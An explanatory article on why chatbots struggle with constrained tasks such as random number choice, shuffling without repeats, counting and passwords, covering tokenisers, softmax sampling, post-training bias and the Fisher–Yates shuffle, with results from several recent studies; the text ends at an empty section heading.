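# Random Lists, Counting and Spelling: Whether Chatbots Can Be Trusted with Simple Constrained Tasks

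## How a chatbot writes, and what a constrained task asks of it

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini are programs that answer written requests in ordinary language. A constrained task is a request with a simple rule that anyone can check the answer against, such as listing exactly twenty towns, writing a sentence without the letter "e", or counting how many times "r" occurs in a word. Chatbots can write working software, yet they sometimes break these simple rules. Researchers have measured these failures closely, especially in 2025 and 2026, but still disagree about the causes.

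A person asked to write the numbers 1 to 10 in random order, each exactly once, can draw ten numbered slips of paper from a hat. A chatbot given the same request has to write the list one fragment of text at a time, unless it hands the job to other software. This process determines which parts of the request are easy for the chatbot and which are hard.

A chatbot is a product that a company builds on a model, a trained network that predicts text. *From Tokens to Agents* (Barolo, 2026), a guide for academic researchers, lists some of what ChatGPT adds to the underlying GPT model: fixed background instructions, filters against harmful replies, and a memory for past chats.

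### Cutting text into tokens

The model works on tokens, not letters. A token may be a whole word, part of a word, a group of digits or a single character. Before the model receives a text, a fixed procedure called a tokeniser splits it into tokens and replaces each one with its index number in a vocabulary. According to Barolo, this vocabulary typically holds between 50,000 and 200,000 entries.

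Developers usually build the vocabulary with byte-pair encoding, a data compression method from 1994 that *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted to words. The method starts with every word in a body of text spelled out in single characters, plus a mark for the end of the word. It counts all neighbouring pairs of symbols, merges the most frequent pair into one new symbol, and repeats this until the vocabulary reaches the size the developers want. The paper's toy example has four words, "low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider". The first merge joins "r" to the end mark, and the next ones make "lo", then "low", then a word-final "er". The tokeniser can then split "lower", which is not among the four words, into "low" and "er".

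The model then receives a pair of index numbers. The number for "low" doesn't show that the piece has three letters or that the middle one is an "o". The model can only have learned these facts from its training text, and this difficulty made "strawberry" a famous test word.

Different tokenisers split the same text differently. *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (Roberts, Han and Albanie, 2026) found that "antidisestablishmentarianism" takes four tokens in a model called Fuyu and nine in the early versions of Meta's Llama. Tokenisers also split numbers differently. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and Dascalu, 2026) reports that Alibaba's Qwen models and the early Llamas give every digit its own token, while newer Llamas and OpenAI's open models have a separate token for every number of up to three digits.

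The way a model splits numbers into tokens directly affects the opening request. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) lists how five tokenisers handle small numbers. In Llama 3, "10" is one token. In Google's Gemma 2 and in Qwen 2.5 it is two, "1" and "0", so 10 begins with the same token as 1. Mistral and Microsoft's Phi also add a token for a leading space, which makes three.

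### Choosing one token at a time

Given the tokens so far, the model computes a raw score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. As Hydari and Iqbal explain in *The Token Not Taken* (2026), a tutorial on why AI systems vary from run to run, the network condenses the text so far into a long list of numbers and multiplies it with a learned list for each vocabulary entry. The result is that entry's logit. A formula called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities:

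p_i = exp(z_i/T) / sum_j exp(z_j/T)

Here z_i is the logit of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature, a setting that the operator can change. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) has a toy case in which the text so far is "The dog chased" and the vocabulary contains only "cat", "ball" and "car", with logits 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1. The formula gives:

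| Temperature | cat | ball | car |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.86 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.19 |

A low temperature widens the gaps between tokens' probabilities and a high one narrows them, but neither changes the ranking. No setting makes a probability exactly zero, because the exponential of any number is positive. Operators who want to exclude unlikely tokens add a step, such as keeping only the twenty most probable.

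Separate software then uses a pseudo-random number generator to draw one token according to the probabilities. Gu, De and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* why this draw does not supply all the randomness the opening request needs. The draw happens outside the model and picks single tokens rather than whole answers. In their example, a program has to choose between "move left" and "move right". Both begin with the same token, so the choice is made at the next one, and it is fair only if the model happens to give "left" and "right" equal probability there.

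A fair first number from 1 to 10 requires exact token probabilities, which depend on the tokeniser. Llama 3's tokeniser gives each number its own token, so each token needs a probability of 0.1. With Gemma's or Qwen's, the token "1" needs 0.2, because both 1 and 10 start with it, and the digits 2 to 9 need 0.1 each. After a "1", the model must split its probability evenly between "0" and whatever ends the number. If the probabilities are wrong, the mix of answers will be wrong even if the generator draws from them perfectly.

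After the software draws a token, it appends the token to the text and feeds the whole text back into the model for the next step. The loop ends when the software draws a special stop token or the reply reaches a length limit. If the reply so far reads "3, 7, 1", those characters are part of the input. They are also the only record of which numbers the model has used, so the model must work out again at each step, from the text, which numbers remain.

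A chatbot of the ordinary design cannot change a token once it has written it. *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (Kuleshov, Arriola and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the design's basic weaknesses, because an early error cannot be corrected later and carries over into the rest of the output. If the model writes a second 7 in the list, it can continue without comment or add a correction underneath, but it cannot change the 7.

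Diffusion language models, the subject of their article, are an exception. They start from a sequence of blanks or random tokens and refine many positions at once over a series of passes. In the simplest version, a blank stays filled once the model has filled it, so developers have to add a step that blanks out some of the finished tokens again to allow revision. Google's Gemma Diffusion starts from random tokens instead of blanks and can change any of them on a later pass. Most chatbots in general use still write from left to right.

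### From base model to chatbot

After its first training, a model is called a base model. It has learned only to predict text, and Barolo points out that it treats an instruction as text to continue, so it may follow a request with a second exercise, as if both came from the same worksheet. Post-training makes it answer the request instead. Developers train it further on examples of requests with good replies, then adjust it to make the replies people prefer more probable. Both steps change the logits, and therefore the odds of every later draw, including draws that are meant to be random.

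In a reasoning mode, the model writes intermediate steps before its answer. These steps are ordinary tokens from the same loop, but the model can use them to draft a list and check it for repeats before answering. In a tool call, the model writes the name of a function and its inputs, and the chatbot's software runs the function and adds the result to the text for the next step. One line of code in the programming language Python is enough to shuffle the numbers 1 to 10.

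One family of models shows most of these stages side by side. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Allen Institute for AI trained a single base model and then post-trained it in separate directions, including a "Think" version that writes out its reasoning first and an "Instruct" version that answers directly and calls functions. Because the institute has published every stage, researchers can give the same task to the base model and its descendants to find out which step of training introduced a fault. This is rarely possible with a commercial chatbot, whose mistakes may come from the model, the settings or the software's failure to use a tool.

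### One item, one output, many outputs

The rules in constrained tasks apply to different things, even though the tasks look alike, and each kind of rule requires something different from the process just described.

Some rules apply to a single item, such as a rule that a word must contain an "r" or have fewer than nine letters. Following them requires information about how a token is spelled, which its index number does not supply.

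Other rules apply to the output as a whole. For example, a list may need to have ten entries, with no repeats or omissions. A list can break these rules even when each entry is acceptable by itself. To follow them, the model has to keep track of what it has already written, which it can no longer change.

Randomness is a property of the many outputs a chatbot would give if people repeated the request, not of any single item or output. It depends on the chatbot's probabilities being right.

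Real instructions freely combine limits on individual words with requirements for the whole text. A sample prompt in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) asks for a short essay on renewable energy that avoids the letter "e", uses no word longer than eight characters, has exactly three paragraphs of at least two sentences each, and includes the words "solar", "carbon" and "wind". The limits on letters and word length apply to each word, while the paragraph count and the required words apply to the whole essay. An automatic checker passes the essay only if it satisfies all four instructions.

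*Validity* means that an output obeys the rule, which anyone can check from that output alone. *Uniformity* means that every allowed output is equally likely, so testing it requires a large number of outputs.

The answer to the opening request must be both valid and random. A permutation is an ordering of a set in which every item appears exactly once, and the numbers 1 to 10 have 10 × 9 × 8 × … × 1 = 3,628,800 permutations. The sequence 1, 2, 3 … 10 is a valid answer because it has no repeats or omissions, but a chatbot that gives it every time is not producing random lists.

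A single reply also can't show whether a chatbot shuffles fairly. A fair shuffle produces 1, 2, 3 … 10 once in 3,628,800 tries on average, as often as any particular jumble. A reader who gets the plain sequence has good reason to be suspicious, but getting 4, 9, 1, 7, 10, 3, 8, 2, 6, 5 isn't evidence enough of a fair shuffle, because the chatbot may give that same jumble to everyone.

A program can fail in the opposite way if it picks each of the ten numbers independently, with equal chances every time. Each pick is random, but only about one list in 2,750 has no repeats. For a list to be both random and free of repeats, the probabilities must change after every entry. Once the reply contains k numbers, each used number needs probability 0 and each unused one needs 1/(10 − k), until the last entry is certain. Softmax can bring a probability close to 0 but never exactly to it, and the small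 chances of a repeat add up. If every step has a 1% chance of a repeat, a list of ten is valid about 90% of the time and a list of fifty about 60%.

Raising the temperature is therefore a poor way to get a better shuffle. It evens out the probabilities of the unused numbers, but it also makes the used numbers and everything else in the vocabulary more likely. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (2026) argues more generally that a model that must put nearly all its probability on valid tokens ends up with a sharper distribution, which is less even across the valid choices, and that the loss grows with the length of the output. The mathematics assumes that probability falls at a steady rate from each token to the next most likely one. An ideal shuffler would instead give equal probability to each unused number and zero to everything else, so validity and uniformity need not conflict. The conflict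 holds for models whose probabilities tail off gradually, and how far real models fit that description needs to be measured.

Testing uniformity by comparing all 3,628,800 orderings of ten numbers would take more replies than anyone can collect, so testers look at something simpler, such as which number comes first. Over 1,000 replies from a fair shuffler, each number should come first about 100 times, give or take ten or so. If 7 comes first 300 times, the shuffler is not fair. Even if every number comes first about 100 times, the shuffler might still favour certain pairs further down the list.

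The results also depend on how the tester collects the sample. Zhao, Du and Wang (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, asked for 1,000 random numbers in a single reply and also made 1,000 separate calls for one number each. In the single reply, the model can use its earlier numbers to even out the totals. In separate calls, it starts each time from the same text and the same probabilities, so any preference for a particular number shows up in full.

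### Why researchers study such easy tasks

Constrained tasks appeal to researchers mostly because they are easy to score. Scoring a chatbot's summary of a novel requires a judge, and judges disagree, but a few lines of code can check a million lists for repeats overnight. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025) introduced *IFBench*, a collection of 300 test prompts limited to constraints that could easily be paired with a checking function in Python. The paper argues that most models had adapted too closely to a small set of familiar rules, such as the 25 in an earlier test, so *IFBench* uses 58 new ones.

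Even easy checks involve some judgement. The checker for the renewable-energy essay first has to find the answer. It looks for a pair of tags around it, takes the last pair if there are several, and uses the full response if there are none. It also strips out bold and italic markings before it examines the letters, because an asterisk could otherwise cause a good answer to fail.

Failures on easy tasks also have fewer possible explanations. A wrong answer about a medieval treaty may mean that the treaty never came up in training, or that the model misread the question. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, chose counting identical symbols because the task has no meaning to interpret, requires no knowledge, and has replies that are either exactly right or wrong. Its simplicity made it practical to test 205 models. They hypothesize that the task also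 measures the ability to carry out long work in which every step depends on all the earlier ones, but they say they have not shown that counting is either necessary or sufficient for such work.

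## Why a single random choice comes out biased

Picking one random number is simpler than shuffling a list. Nothing can be repeated or left out, and any whole number in the range is valid, so the chatbot only has to choose each number with equal probability. Chatbots that answer without outside software still fail to do this, and some models give nearly everyone the same number.

### What a fair draw requires

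A draw is biased when the model's token probabilities differ from the intended ones. To simulate a coin that lands on heads 70% of the time, the model must assign a probability of 0.7 to "heads" and 0.3 to "tails".

An answer of several tokens needs a whole set of probabilities that fit together. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, calculates the chance of each number from the model's probabilities instead of collecting replies and counting them. With a tokeniser that gives every digit its own token, the chance of 17 is

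P(17) = P("1") × P("7" after "1") × P(stop after "17")

The stop factor matters because 1 and 17 begin with the same token. Without it, the calculated chance of answering 1 would include every reply of 17.

To draw fairly from 1 to 100 with such a tokeniser, a model has to give a probability of 0.12 to an opening "1", because twelve of the numbers begin with that digit, and 0.11 to each of the digits 2 to 9. After the "1", it has to give 1/12 to stopping, 2/12 to "0" (which leads to both 10 and 100) and 1/12 to each other digit. After "10", it has to give equal probability to stopping and to a second "0". An error at any of these points makes some numbers too common and others too rare.

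Written reasoning adds another difficulty because it may already contain a number before the model answers, and the answer token is then close to certain. The draw can be fair only if the possible pieces of reasoning lead to each number equally often. In one example from Gu and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro had to pick a digit from 0 to 9. In its reasoning, it correctly gave each digit a chance of 1/10, described a call to an internal random number generator, and wrote that the generator had produced a 3. The model has no such generator, and it then answered 8 instead of 3.

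### The same few numbers

In *Can LLMs Generate Random Numbers?*, Renda, Hopkins and Carbin (2023) asked ChatGPT-4 and Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, for random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. Both models produced some numbers far more often than others.

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) measured this bias in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*. They sent each request to OpenAI's GPT-4o in 200 separate calls at temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unaltered. When asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, GPT-4o answered 42 in 78% of calls and used only 15 of the 100 numbers. When the range was 1 to 10, it answered 7 in 97% of calls. Coin flips came up heads 85% of the time, 47% of random letters were G, and random decimals between 0 and 1 all fell within 0.27 to 0.76.

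People also favour 7, but far less strongly. Ansari cites a pooled survey in which 28% of 1,770 people named it when asked for the first number between 0 and 9 that came to mind.

Telling a model not to pick its most frequent number shifts the bias to another number. When Jang and colleagues added "Do not pick 42" to the prompt, GPT-4o never picked 42, but it answered 37 in 52% of calls. When asked for a number from 1 to 10 other than 7, it answered 3 in 71% of calls.

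Stating the probabilities outright didn't help either. When told to answer A with probability 70% and B with probability 30%, GPT-4o answered A all 200 times. When the researchers swapped the percentages, it answered B all 200 times. The instruction affected which answer GPT-4o gave, but didn't make its answers vary. When asked for 1 or 5 with equal probability, and never 2, 3 or 4, it always answered 1. Each reply was valid, but the distribution was as uneven as possible.

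Researchers usually express such errors as a *total variation distance*, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. The distance runs from 0, when the two sets are identical, to 1, when they do not overlap. For the 70/30 request, A's probability is 0.3 too high and B's is 0.3 too low, so the distance is 0.3.

GPT-4o dates from 2024, which makes it an old model. Jang and colleagues therefore repeated the tests on five other families, again with 200 calls for each request:

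| Model | Commonest number from 1 to 100 | Share of calls | Different numbers used |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 42 | 78% | 15 |
| GPT-5.4 | 73 | 11% | 59 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47 | 100% | 1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 53 | 89% | 4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42 | 91% | 8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1 | 33% | 18 |

In 200 fair draws, about 87 of the 100 numbers would turn up, and the most common would have a share of around 3%. GPT-5.4 came much closer to this than the others, though its most frequent number still turned up several times as often as it should have. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 47 every time. Results also varied by task. Gemini 3 Flash picked 42 in 91% of its answers but flipped a nearly fair coin (distance 0.055), while GPT-5.4's coin flips split about 70/30.

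Other teams found the same failure with larger samples. Gu and colleagues made 1,024 separate calls for each request to Gemini and Qwen models, and statistical tests rejected every set of answers, whether the request was for digits, decimals or values from a bell curve. Qwen3-32B and Gemini 3.0 Pro failed, as did the smaller or older models. Zhao and colleagues tested eleven models on fifteen distributions. When each answer came from a separate call, ten models failed on all fifteen, and the eleventh passed only on a 70/30 coin. A test on 1,000 answers can detect quite small deviations, so a failed test alone doesn't show a collapse like GPT-4o's.

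The answer a chatbot gives most often may depend on the order of the options rather than on the word itself, although order should make no difference to a random choice. Gu and colleagues asked for a random choice from "left, right, up, down, fire", and "up" came out most often. When they reordered the list as "up, down, left, right, fire", the most common answers were "left" and "right".

### Why a higher temperature does not help

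Raising the temperature looks like the obvious remedy. How much it would have to rise depends on the gap between the logits of the two leading answers. From the softmax formula, the ratio of their probabilities is

p_A / p_B = exp(gap / T)

Jang and colleagues measured a gap of 14.75 in GPT-4o when they asked for a 70/30 split. Without any instruction about probabilities, the gap was 6.5, so the request pushed the two answers further apart.

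Take a gap of 14. At temperature 1, A is about 1.2 million times as likely as B. At 2, the highest value OpenAI's interface accepts, it is still about 1,100 times as likely. A 70/30 split requires exp(14/T) to equal 0.7/0.3, which gives

T = 14 / ln(0.7/0.3) = 14 / 0.847 ≈ 16.5

A temperature of 16.5 would also raise the probability of every other token in the vocabulary. Suppose 100,000 irrelevant tokens have logits 50 below that of A. At temperature 1, their probabilities are negligible. At 16.5, each has about a twentieth of A's probability, and their combined probability is thousands of times A's, so the reply would almost certainly be nonsense.

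No single temperature would suit every request. When Jang and colleagues asked for three options at 50%, 30% and 20%, the gap between the top two was 3.75, so matching their requested ratio would take a temperature of about 7.3. No finite temperature can make a coin flip exactly fair if "heads" starts ahead of "tails", because temperature never changes the ranking of tokens.

Gu and colleagues tested this remedy by varying the temperature for Qwen3 models from 0 to 2 and then raising it as far as 10. The answers moved somewhat closer to the requested distribution but failed the statistical tests at every setting, and at the highest temperatures the models often did not give a number in the required format. Settings that exclude unlikely tokens did not fix the problem either, but they add little to the bias, most of which is already in the model's own probabilities. Ansari found that one common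 cut-off, which keeps only the most probable tokens that together make up 95% of the probability, typically added just 0.035 to the distance from a fair draw.

### What post-training changes

Base models are noticeably better at random choices than the chatbots built from them. Jang and colleagues compared three base models with their post-trained versions on five requests: an even choice among five numbers, a fair coin, a 70/30 coin and two uneven choices among five options. The table gives the average distance from the requested probabilities.

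| Model | Base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |

The base models are also unreliable. All three missed both uneven five-way targets by 0.3 or more. Post-training made the errors considerably larger on average, although Llama's distance from the target on the 70/30 coin fell from 0.15 to 0.02.

The damage builds up during post-training. Jang and colleagues ran the same five requests on every stage of OLMo-2, the predecessor of Olmo 3. The base model's average distance was 0.236. It rose to 0.321 after training on example replies, to 0.411 after training on people's preferences between two replies, and to 0.442 after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Each stage starts from the one before, so these figures don't measure how much damage any one kind of training would do by itself.

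Further training does not always have this effect. Qwen2.5-Coder starts from the same base model as the Qwen chatbot, but its developers trained it on trillions more tokens of ordinary text prediction instead of teaching it to follow instructions. Its distance was 0.168, slightly better than the base model's 0.203, while the chatbot's was 0.540.

The comparison was not quite even. The researchers gave the base models three worked examples in the prompt, because base models do not reliably follow bare instructions, and gave the post-trained models none. To test whether the examples caused the gap, they kept the prompt fixed and changed only the model's weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts. They subtracted the base model's weights from the post-trained model's and added a fraction of the difference to the base model. For Qwen2.5, the distance rose from 0.198 with none of the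 difference added to 0.291 with half, 0.459 with all of it, and 0.519 with 125%. The examples in the prompt therefore cannot explain the gap.

Ansari reached the same conclusion using exact probabilities. In all 15 pairs of base and post-trained models that gave usable answers, the post-trained model was further from a fair draw. For numbers from 1 to 30, the distance for Google's Gemma 3 4B rose from 0.135 to 0.966, almost the largest value possible, because the post-trained model put nearly all its probability on 17. Gu and colleagues looked at the digits 0 to 9 in Olmo 3. The base model gave each digit between 6% and 14%, while the "Think" version, with its reasoning switched off, put 69% on the digit 3.

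Ansari's figures also show that post-training changes the kind of number that models give. Base models return multiples of ten (excluding the ends of the range) about as often as a fair draw would, while post-trained models return them at most 12% as often as a fair draw would. Base models already return the first and last numbers of the range less often than the rest, and post-trained models almost never do. Both patterns make the answers look random to a person. However, post-trained models do not all favour the same number. For ranges beyond 1 to 10, no number was the most common answer in more than 42% of the post-trained cases.

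The way developers score replies may partly explain the bias. Suppose people who rate random numbers find 42 slightly more pleasing than 58. A model trained to earn the highest average rating does best by answering 42 every time, because each reply is scored on its own and variety across replies isn't rewarded. Jang and colleagues suggest that such scoring selects for collapse. Scoring cannot be the whole explanation, because Mistral's distance more than doubled even though the public description of its post-training mentions only example replies and no learning from ratings. *UnpredictaBench* (2026), a test of whether repeated outputs match a target distribution, cites earlier work in which training on examples also reduced variety.

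Larger models are not necessarily better at choosing randomly. Renda and colleagues found that among the early Llama base models, the bigger ones made smaller errors, but Alpaca, a version trained to follow instructions, made larger ones. The advantage of size seems to disappear after post-training. Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, found that larger post-trained models did no better than one with only 1.5 billion weights. But post-training does not always lead a model to give a single answer. GPT-5.4, which is also post-trained, used 59 different numbers.

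### Describing without drawing

Models can usually explain what a 70/30 split is even when they cannot produce one. Jang and colleagues tested this by giving GPT-4o the same five tasks with ten different prompts. Eight prompts asked for one answer per call. Some of these told the model how biased its earlier answers had been, one supplied twenty examples in the right proportions, and others asked for step-by-step reasoning. For these eight, the average distance stayed between 0.43 and 0.52. The other two prompts asked the model to describe the distribution, either as a list of twenty typical outcomes or as a table of probabilities from which ordinary software then made the draws. Both reduced the distance to 0.03.

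The second result is less impressive than it looks, because the prompt stated the probabilities and the model mostly had to repeat them. A harder test used opinion polls, where the model had to supply the figures itself. Some researchers use chatbots in place of survey respondents. They describe a person by age, sex, race, education, income and party, ask the chatbot to answer as that person, and add up the answers from many profiles. On 100 questions from the Pew Research Center, this method missed the real results by an average distance of 0.46. Asking GPT-4o directly how the public would divide gave an average distance of 0.22, which is less than half as large but still a sizeable error.

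The profiles failed partly because their answers varied so little. When Jang and colleagues put the same question to the same profile 50 times, all 50 answers were identical in 57 of 100 cases. A profile with six traits stands for many thousands of people, who disagree with one another, so its answers should vary even if a single person's might not.

One of the eight prompts shows why explaining the method does not help. It told GPT-4o to follow a standard procedure for random choice: lay the options end to end between 0 and 1, draw a random number in that range, and return the option it falls on. For the 70/30 task, A covers everything from 0 to 0.7 and B covers the rest. GPT-4o carried out the last step correctly in every call, but the "random" numbers it wrote down ranged only from 0.23 to 0.65, so they always landed on A. The bias had moved from the choice of option to the choice of number.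 In an even choice among five numbers, the model's answer matched the number it had drawn in only 37.5% of calls. Models do much better when someone else supplies the random number.

Arabi and colleagues found the same gap in a small Qwen model. It correctly named the type and settings of a requested distribution at least 90% of the time for five of six common types. Yet for a coin that should show heads 0.5% of the time, it gave heads a probability of 68%. Of the methods they tried that left the model unchanged, the best removed only 19% of the error.

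They then retrained the model, using a score that depends on the whole set of replies. The model answers the same request many times, and each reply earns

reward = 2 × (requested probability − share of the other replies with the same answer)

Suppose that 50 out of 64 flips of a supposedly fair coin are heads. For each heads reply, 49 of the other 63 are also heads, or 78%, so the reward is −0.56. For each tails reply, 13 of the other 63 are also tails, or 21%, so the reward is +0.59. Training therefore makes tails more likely, and this effect weakens as the coin approaches 50/50. After one to three hours of training on a graphics processor, the model gave a 4% chance of heads to a coin that should have had a 0.5% chance. This is still eight times too high, but far better than 68%. The model also largely kept its other abilities. Writing token by token therefore does not make the bias unavoidable.

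### Patrols, quizzes and passwords

A biased choice does little harm when someone wants help picking a film, but it matters when another person can learn the pattern and exploit it.

In a test by Gu and colleagues, a chatbot guards four servers, A to D, by inspecting one at each request. An attacker who has studied its habits attacks one server and succeeds unless the chatbot inspects that one. The best defence is to inspect each server a quarter of the time, which holds the attacker to a 75% success rate. The prompt explained this and asked for equal chances. Over 1,024 calls, Gemini 3.1 Pro inspected C 70% of the time and B 30%, and almost never inspected A or D. An attacker who always chose D would have succeeded 99.9% of the time. The figure was the same for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 96.6% for Gemini 3 Flash.

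Chatbots show the same bias when they write multiple-choice quizzes. Gu and colleagues asked Gemini models to write a question with four options and give the correct answer, and the models put it at C much more often than anywhere else. That prompt did not mention the answer's position, but asking for an even spread doesn't solve the problem. Zhao and colleagues had six models write 1,000 medical questions each and told them to spread the correct answers randomly and evenly over the four positions. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B put 54.6% of them at C and only 4.5% at A, so a student who knew no medicine could score nearly 55% by always choosing C. GPT-4o put 46.8% at B and 5.5% at D.

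Made-up data can have these biases too. In another test, Zhao and colleagues asked for 1,000 descriptions of people in coats, with seven colours in equal shares and ethnic groups in their US census proportions. In Llama 3.3's descriptions, 96% of the people wore green. GPT-4o's descriptions included no Hispanic people, although the prompt specified 20%.

Passwords are the most practical example, because a password is safe only if nobody can guess it. For *Vibe Password Generation*, published in February 2026, the security firm Irregular asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a password in 50 separate conversations. It got only 30 different passwords, and one 16-character password came up 18 times. An attacker who tried that one first would have been right 36% of the time.

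The password's characters were not random, as the full set of 50 shows. Most of the passwords began with a G, and none contained the same character twice. Only about one in six truly random 16-character passwords has no repeats, so 50 in a row could hardly happen by chance. The password does mix capitals, small letters, digits and symbols, and popular strength checkers rated it excellent, but those checkers score passwords as if their characters were random.

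Security specialists measure a password's strength in bits, where each extra bit doubles the number of guesses an attacker needs. A random 16-character password from Irregular's set of 70 characters has about 98 bits. Irregular estimated that Claude's passwords had about 27, based on the frequency of each character at each position. Using the probabilities that OpenAI's interface reports, it estimated that a 20-character password from GPT-5.2 had about 20 bits, while a random one that long would have more than 120. Twenty bits correspond to roughly a million guesses, which even an old computer can try quickly. Both estimates are rough, and Claude's is probably too high because Irregular treated each position separately, although the characters clearly depend on one another.

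Raising the temperature to 1, the highest value Claude allows, made little difference, and the most common password still appeared twice in ten tries. The OECD's *AI-Generated Passwords Found Predictable and Insecure, Experts Warn* (2026), an entry in a register of AI incidents, relays advice to replace any such passwords already in use.

The security expert Bruce Schneier writes in *LLMs Generate Predictable Passwords* (2026) that generating passwords is precisely the sort of task these models should be bad at. He still considers the weakness a real problem, because AI agents acting without supervision will be creating accounts. Irregular found that coding agents already write predictable passwords into software, sometimes when the user has not mentioned a password. These agents can run a one-line command that produces a properly random password, but whether they do can depend on a single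 word in the request. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 usually ran the command when asked to "generate" a password, and made one up itself when asked to "suggest" one.

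## Random sequences and orders without repeats or omissions

A random ordering of the numbers 1 to 50 takes fifty random choices in a row, so bias in any one of them can affect the result. It also takes memory, because each choice must exclude every number already used. In a series of dice rolls, by contrast, each roll must be independent of the earlier ones, and repeats are normal. Models have trouble with both tasks. They sometimes repeat an item in an ordering, and they tend to avoid repeats when writing random digits.

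### Fifty numbers, each exactly once

As in a list of ten, the correct probabilities change after every entry: used numbers drop to zero and the unused ones share the rest equally. With fifty numbers, the steps look like this:

| Place in the list | Numbers still unused | Probability each should have |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 50 | 2% |
| 26th | 25 | 4% |
| 41st | 10 | 10% |
| 49th | 2 | 50% |
| 50th | 1 | 100% |

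When a model lists the numbers from 1 to 50 in random order, the first choice requires no memory, but all fifty numbers must be equally likely. A model that picks one number more often than the others will get this wrong. By the last choice, only one number is missing, and the model has to find it by comparing the 49 numbers in the reply with the range from 1 to 50.

Forgetting earlier numbers also causes more repeats as the list grows. In a list of 50, a random draw that ignored the reply so far would repeat a number 2% of the time at the second place, half the time at the 26th, and 98% of the time at the last. A model with fair probabilities and a poor memory would therefore make most of its errors late in the list. Perfect memory would prevent repeats and omissions, but if the model gave one number a much higher probability than the rest, its lists would still tend to start the same way.

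The tokeniser can make it harder to keep track of which numbers have been used. If it gives every digit its own token, the model should start the list with "1" with a probability of 0.22, because eleven of the fifty numbers begin with 1. Once the list contains 12 and 17, nine of the 48 unused numbers begin with 1, so the probability of starting the next number with "1" should fall to about 0.19. After a "1", the model must also rule out "2" and "7" as the next digit.

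### The Fisher–Yates shuffle

Ordinary software avoids the memory problem with a procedure called the Fisher–Yates shuffle. The program puts the numbers in a row, draws a random position from 1 to 50, and swaps the number there with the one in the last place. The last place is then finished. The program next draws from 1 to 49 and swaps that number into the 49th place, and it continues until a single number is left. With the numbers 1 to 5, a run might go like this:

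| Range of the draw | Position drawn | Unfinished part of the row | Finished part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 2 | 1 5 3 4 | 2 |
| 1 to 4 | 1 | 4 5 3 | 1 2 |
| 1 to 3 | 3 | 4 5 | 3 1 2 |
| 1 to 2 | 1 | 5 | 4 3 1 2 |

The result is 5, 4, 3, 1, 2. No number can appear twice or go missing, because a swap only moves numbers. The shuffle is also fair, because each ordering comes from exactly one series of draws and every series has the same probability, 1/5 × 1/4 × 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/120. *Verifying the Fisher-Yates Shuffle Algorithm in Dafny* (2025) gives a machine-checked proof that the procedure produces each ordering of a list of n items with probability 1/n!, where n! is the number of possible orderings. Fifty numbers have about 3 × 10^64 possible orderings.

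The range of the draw has to shrink with each step. If every draw is made from all the positions, three items give 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 equally likely series of draws but only six orderings. Since 27 is not divisible by 6, some orderings must come up more often than others.

A fair shuffle also needs a minimum amount of randomness. *Evaluating Frontier LLMs on PhD-Level Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), which tests models on a textbook about randomised algorithms, includes the argument that any method of producing a fair ordering of n items needs at least log₂(n!) random bits on average. For fifty numbers this is about 214 bits, more than twice as many as in a random 16-character password.

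A chatbot that writes the list itself gets all its randomness from the token draws, and a draw supplies very little when one token is much more likely than the rest. If the model gave one number a 99% chance at every step and a single alternative 1%, fifty draws would supply about 4 bits of randomness, as much as a fair choice among sixteen lists. The chatbot cannot follow the swapping procedure in its answer because it cannot change a number it has already written. It would have to write out the rows in its reasoning or run a program.

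### How slips add up

In a list of the right length, each repeat causes an omission because it takes another number's place. For example, if a reply has 50 entries, all between 1 and 50, but only 47 different numbers, it contains three repeats and is missing three numbers.

A list of the wrong length breaks this link. A reply with 52 entries can include every number and still have two repeats, while one with 48 entries can have no repeats and still miss two numbers. An entry outside the range, such as 51, also takes the place of a number without causing a repeat. If the length is right, every entry is in range and there are no repeats, the list is complete and a reader does not need to check for omissions separately.

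A program that drew fifty numbers at random from 1 to 50, with no memory of earlier draws, would miss about 18 of them on average, because each number has a 36% chance (0.98 to the power of 50) of never coming up. The first repeat would probably occur by the ninth draw. The chance of a valid list is 0.036% for ten items and about 3 in 10^21 for fifty. A model that produces one valid list of fifty is therefore almost certainly using the earlier part of its reply.

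Even a model with a good memory can make mistakes in a long list, though. If it gets each entry right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, a list of 100 entries will be flawless only 37% of the time. For 99% of such lists to be flawless, the model would need to get each entry right 99.99% of the time.

Real errors are unlikely to be independent, so the error rate per entry doesn't determine how many lists are flawless. Suppose that 1% of all entries are wrong in a large set of 100-item lists. If every list contains exactly one mistake, none of them is flawless. If one list in a hundred is entirely wrong and the others are perfect, 99% are flawless. Testers therefore have to count the flawless lists directly.

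### Repeats and omissions in practice

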